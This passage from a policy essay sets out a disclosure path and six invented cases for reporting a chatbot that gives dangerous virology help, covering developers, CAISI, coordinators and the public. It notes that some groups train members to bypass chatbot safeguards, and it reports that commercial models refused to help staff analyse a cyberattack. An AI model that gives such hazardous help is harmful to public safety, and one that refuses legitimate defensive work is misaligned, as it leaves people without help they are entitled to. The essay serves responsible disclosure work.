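| Developer | Day 3 | Outline on day 3, details by secure channel | When a person replies | Not normally, since it has the logs |
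| Technical government body | Day 7 | Outline on day 7, details on request | On request, or if the developer stays silent | Only if staff need it and can't safely produce it, after an export-control check |
| Coordinator | Day 7 | Outline on day 7 | A specialist may read it offline | No |
| Other affected developers and hosting companies | Day 7 | Outline on day 7 | Only if they can't find the problem themselves | No |
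| People building defences | Day 14 | The part that concerns their work | No | Only through a vetted scheme |
| Public | Day 30, or earlier after a fix | Outline, at the same time | Not by default; review every six months | No |

### Why the developer gets a short head start

One alternative is to tell only the developer at first, as Project Zero does with software vendors. Another is to tell the developer and the government in the same hour, so that neither can suppress the report.

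A developer can ignore a report without anyone knowing if no one else receives it. But an official who hears about the finding at the same time as the developer may act before anyone has checked it, and the Fable 5 shutdown showed how quickly that can happen. A head start of two working days gives the developer time to find the conversation and prepare something useful to tell officials. If the developer does nothing, the head start delays officials by at most four days, including a weekend.

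Telling the developer first is pointless if the developer can't change the copies in use, and dangerous if somebody may be preparing an attack. In either case, the finder should tell both at once.

### Why technical staff come before politicians

A small testing office may struggle to get a reply from a chief executive whom a cabinet secretary can reach by phone within minutes. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, is in a weak position. Third Way, a think tank, considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for reliable, systematic safety assessments. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research from disclose.io, reported in July that CAISI had lost its third director in six months and had no place in Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws.

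However, a political office can't tell whether a chatbot's answers about virology are correct. Third Way points out that the officials who were warned about Fable 5 had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations.

The finder therefore needs a backup for CAISI. If nobody there replies within three working days, she can try another technical body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, after checking that she can legally send the report abroad. If no technical body replies within a week, she can take the reviewers' written assessment to a political office. In an urgent case, she contacts technical staff and the police on the same day.

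### Why most of the deadlines are fixed

A trivial bypass doesn't deserve the same deadline as help with a pandemic virus, but if deadlines vary with severity, a company that wants more time could dispute the severity score. Experts struggle to agree on severity even for ordinary software flaws. *Policy Pulse* reports that when the Commerce Department's inspector general examined the national vulnerability database, independent evaluators gave consistent severity scores only 12% of the time.

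A single deadline for all findings would avoid that argument but would be far too slow when an attack may be under way. The path therefore sets fixed dates for serious findings, which the finder shortens only for observable events, such as a public post containing the method. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach to software. From September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to report it and 72 hours to provide an assessment.

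The exact numbers are judgment calls, because nobody has measured whether 30 days works better than 20 for a chatbot. The 30-day deadline is for telling the public something. The developer may need months to build a lasting filter, and keeps working after the deadline.

### Who decides on publication

CERT/CC leaves researchers free to publish whenever they like. For a dangerous capability, that freedom creates a risk known as the unilateralist's curse, in which one researcher who misjudges the danger can publish even if all the others would hold back. A coordinator with full control over publication would reduce that risk, but it might become reluctant to embarrass the companies that fund it.

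Dividing the decision by layer avoids the worst problems of both options. Once the date arrives, the finder can release the headline claim and the outline on her own, but she needs the coordinator's agreement to release anything more. Until a coordinator exists for such findings, her two reviewers and a biosecurity specialist from another organisation could decide by majority vote.

The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious about publishing the headline. Its guidance would let a tester tell trusted networks that an unnamed model can be exploited, but would keep findings about an exploitable weakness from the public until it is fixed. This protects people while the developer works on a fix, but if the developer never acts, the public never finds out. A general statement about expert help with biology also tells attackers little, because the Virology Capabilities Test published much the same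 claim in 2025.

### Case 1: a hosted model with a responsive developer

The six cases are invented, and each begins on Monday 1 February 2027 so that the dates are easy to compare. In this case, the virologist reports to a company that wants to fix the problem.

- **1 February.** She stops after four answers, saves the conversation and writes her summary.
- **4 February.** Both reviewers judge the answers correct and can't get them from a search engine. They rate the finding serious, and she emails the developer.
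- **5 February.** A safety engineer replies with a secure upload link. She sends her questions, and staff find the conversation in their logs.
- **8 February.** She tells CAISI. Its staff call the developer and learn that engineers are already testing a temporary block.
- **10 February.** The block goes live. The logs show similar questions from two other accounts, both apparently students.
- **15 February.** She warns the SBRC and a health agency, because a lasting filter is still weeks away.
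- **3 March.** She publishes the general claim without naming the model.
- **27 April.** The developer has had a permanent filter running for a week, and CAISI has tested it. She and the company name the model and say how long the repair took.

CAISI tests the filter because she would have to produce more hazardous text to do it herself. The temporary block is the difficult part because it also stops biologists with good reasons to ask. *Policy Pulse* describes a similar problem in cybersecurity. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked several commercial models to analyse the attack, but all of them refused, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. A broad block on virology could leave a hospital laboratory without help during an outbreak. The developer should therefore keep the block narrow, give it an end date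 and offer vetted biologists a way around it.

### Case 2: a hosted model with a silent developer

This time the email on 4 February gets only an automated reply. On 8 February the virologist asks her reviewers whether they know anyone at the company, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they needed personal contacts on the right teams to draw attention to their own findings. She also tells CAISI and CERT/CC, and includes the date of her first message.

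By 11 February the developer has not replied. She gives CAISI's technical staff the method so that they can ask the chatbot her questions and call the company with their own results. On 15 February she warns the people building defences. She also privately tells the cloud companies that sell access to the model, since they can filter their customers' requests.

She publishes the general claim on 3 March, still without the model's name. If nothing has changed by early May, a coordinator could publicly name the developer and, without mentioning biology, say it has left a serious report unanswered for three months. CERT/CC may decline to do this for a finding outside its usual work.

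None of this guarantees a repair. CAISI can't order one, and according to SC Media, Gold Eagle mainly coordinates work on software flaws and doesn't direct companies to fix them. A finder in the EU is better placed, because the AI Office can investigate and the Commission can restrict the model. The American finder at least doesn't have to wait indefinitely for a reply, as Barton-Cooper might have done after his report to xAI. Officials hear about her finding within a week, and the people who can prepare for an attack hear about it within two weeks.

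### Case 3: an open-weight model

Telling the developer first protects nobody if thousands of people have already downloaded the model, so the virologist tells the developer, CAISI and CERT/CC on the same day, 4 February. The developer confirms the finding on 5 February and identifies the largest companies that run the model for customers.

On 8 February she warns those companies and the people building defences, a week earlier than for a hosted model. The hosting companies add filters. The developer considers removing the model from its download page, which would slow down new users. But people might take a sudden removal as a sign that the existing copies are worth keeping, so the developer decides to release its next version early and retire the old one at the same time.

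She publishes the general claim on 3 March. The model's name stays private because no fix will ever reach every copy. Her reviewers reconsider withholding the name on 1 August, by which time newer models may have made the capability so common that the name no longer helps an attacker.

The developer has far more control before it releases the weights. In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model already in use, four days before its weights were due out. According to *Policy Pulse*, the model failed to run code of its choosing on any of 41 realistic targets, while leading models succeeded on about 20 on average. If the result had been alarming, the developer would have had four days to reconsider the release. A finder who learns that a hosted model's weights are due out soon should therefore report a serious finding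 to the developer and the government that day.

### Case 4: the same finding at several companies

The developer replies on 5 February and adds that its staff got equally good answers from two rivals' chatbots. The virologist doesn't test those chatbots herself. On 8 February she gives the headline claim and the outline to CAISI and asks it to contact the other major developers. The first developer also alerts fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum. Both routes are useful because some affected companies may not be Forum members.

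By 10 February, five companies have confirmed the problem. CAISI suggests that on 15 February all five introduce a temporary block that covers a wider range of questions than the finding does. Four agree, and the fifth asks for another month.

EBRC (2024), an engineering biology consortium, advised the US government that test results should not be shared widely until developers had been given "sufficient opportunity" to patch the tested models and any others very likely to share the flaw. A company can have enough opportunity without using it, so the slowest developer can't veto publication. The four companies introduce their blocks on 15 February, and the virologist publishes on 3 March.

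She writes about "several widely used chatbots" and names none of them. If she named only the four that had acted, readers could easily work out which major chatbot was still giving the answers. She can name all five once the fifth company has acted. If it never does, the coordinator or the three-person group has to decide whether to name it.

She can do all this because she didn't begin with a private bounty, whose agreement might have kept her from telling the other companies.

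### Case 5: a finder bound by a confidentiality agreement

A developer hired the finder, a biologist, to test its chatbot before release. On 1 February she discovers that the public version still gives the answers she warned about. Her contract forbids her from discussing the work with outsiders, so she can't choose her own reviewers.

On 2 February she takes the agreement to a lawyer. On 4 February she writes to the developer and asks for a repair date, an independent reviewer whom the agreement already covers, and written permission to tell CAISI. She gives the developer until 15 February. If it agrees, she rejoins the ordinary path about a week late.

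Suppose it refuses and says that her finding isn't serious. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2024 that contracted testers and companies had no clear way to settle such a disagreement, and that people in her position had no whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 has since protected some employees who work on these risks, but an outside contractor may not qualify.

The federal trade-secrets law may offer another route, since it protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to an official or a lawyer. A dangerous chatbot isn't necessarily illegal, but if the developer publicly denied the capability after reading her report, it may have broken SB 53's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Her lawyer could then consider a confidential report to California's attorney general, limited to the headline claim and the evidence that the denial was false.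 She might still face a claim for breach of contract.

She shouldn't publish in the meantime. In July 2026, about five weeks after research on an iPhone flaw was published, a US federal judge ordered a security firm and a former contractor to take it down. *Policy Pulse* reports that the case rested on trade secrets and contract terms, while most promises to protect researchers cover only claims under anti-hacking laws. The firm maintained that its research was independent.

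If her lawyer finds no protected route, the path ends with the developer, which is bad for anyone who might be harmed. This would have been easier to prevent before she signed. SecureBio has published reports on its pre-release assessments independently of the developers, so at least some companies will accept terms that allow this.

### Case 6: signs that someone is already using the capability

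On 1 February the virologist sees a forum post asking where to buy equipment for a procedure. The wording closely matches the answers the chatbot gave her that morning. The poster may be a student, but she can't safely assume the post is innocent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to bypass chatbots' safeguards for help with weapons and attacks.

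She saves a copy of the post and doesn't reply, since a reply might warn the author. Within the hour she calls the FBI and reports what she has seen. She then contacts the developer and CAISI by every route they publish, and asks for a secure way to send her questions that day. Meanwhile, her reviewers begin checking the answers. Investigators may need the output in this case, because the matching words are part of the evidence.

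On 2 February the developer preserves its logs, searches them for similar conversations and temporarily blocks the whole subject. By 3 February a health agency has warned hospitals and DNA companies what to watch for, without mentioning the chatbot. The virologist leaves the public announcement to the authorities, because news coverage could make a suspect flee or destroy evidence. If people need to protect themselves, the health agency should tell them immediately.

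By 5 February the police may have found that the author is a student with an unusual assignment. The developer can then narrow its block, and the finding returns to the dates for a serious case. The false alarm has taken up a few days' work at several organisations and left some biologists without answers. That is acceptable for a rare event, but the forum post has to be specific enough to justify calling the police. If finders called them whenever a stranger asked a chatbot about viruses, investigators would soon ignore the reports.

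### Where the path gives a poor answer

Most of the path depends on people replying to messages, so even a well-designed plan can fail if nobody monitors an inbox. Atanda and colleagues at RAND tested the questions from their *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* in a tabletop exercise with invented scenarios, then on real projects. A similar exercise for this path would put a finder, a developer, CAISI and a DNA company through the six cases. It should include real messages to the published addresses, marked as a drill, to measure how long replies take.

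The path also assumes that the finder can recognise expert virology. A school pupil who gets alarming answers can't judge them and probably doesn't know any reviewers. The pupil should stop asking, save the conversation and send the headline claim to the developer, with a copy to CAISI or the national equivalent. Many such reports will be wrong, so a busy office may miss a correct one.

The worst case is a dangerous capability in a foreign developer's open-weight model, found by someone who has no government contact she trusts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, so this case may become more common. The developer may have to share her report with its own government. If her government wants the capability, or treats contact with foreign agencies as disloyal, the step meant to provide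 oversight could put her in danger.

CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports, but it is American and may not take a biology case. IBBIS, the non-profit that holds the sensitive data from the toxin-screening study, could help her reach companies that screen DNA orders. Companies abroad that host the model could add filters. She would send each of them only the main claim and an outline of the evidence, after considering whether even that could identify her or break her country's laws. She would withhold the method, though anyone with a copy of the model could still discover it.
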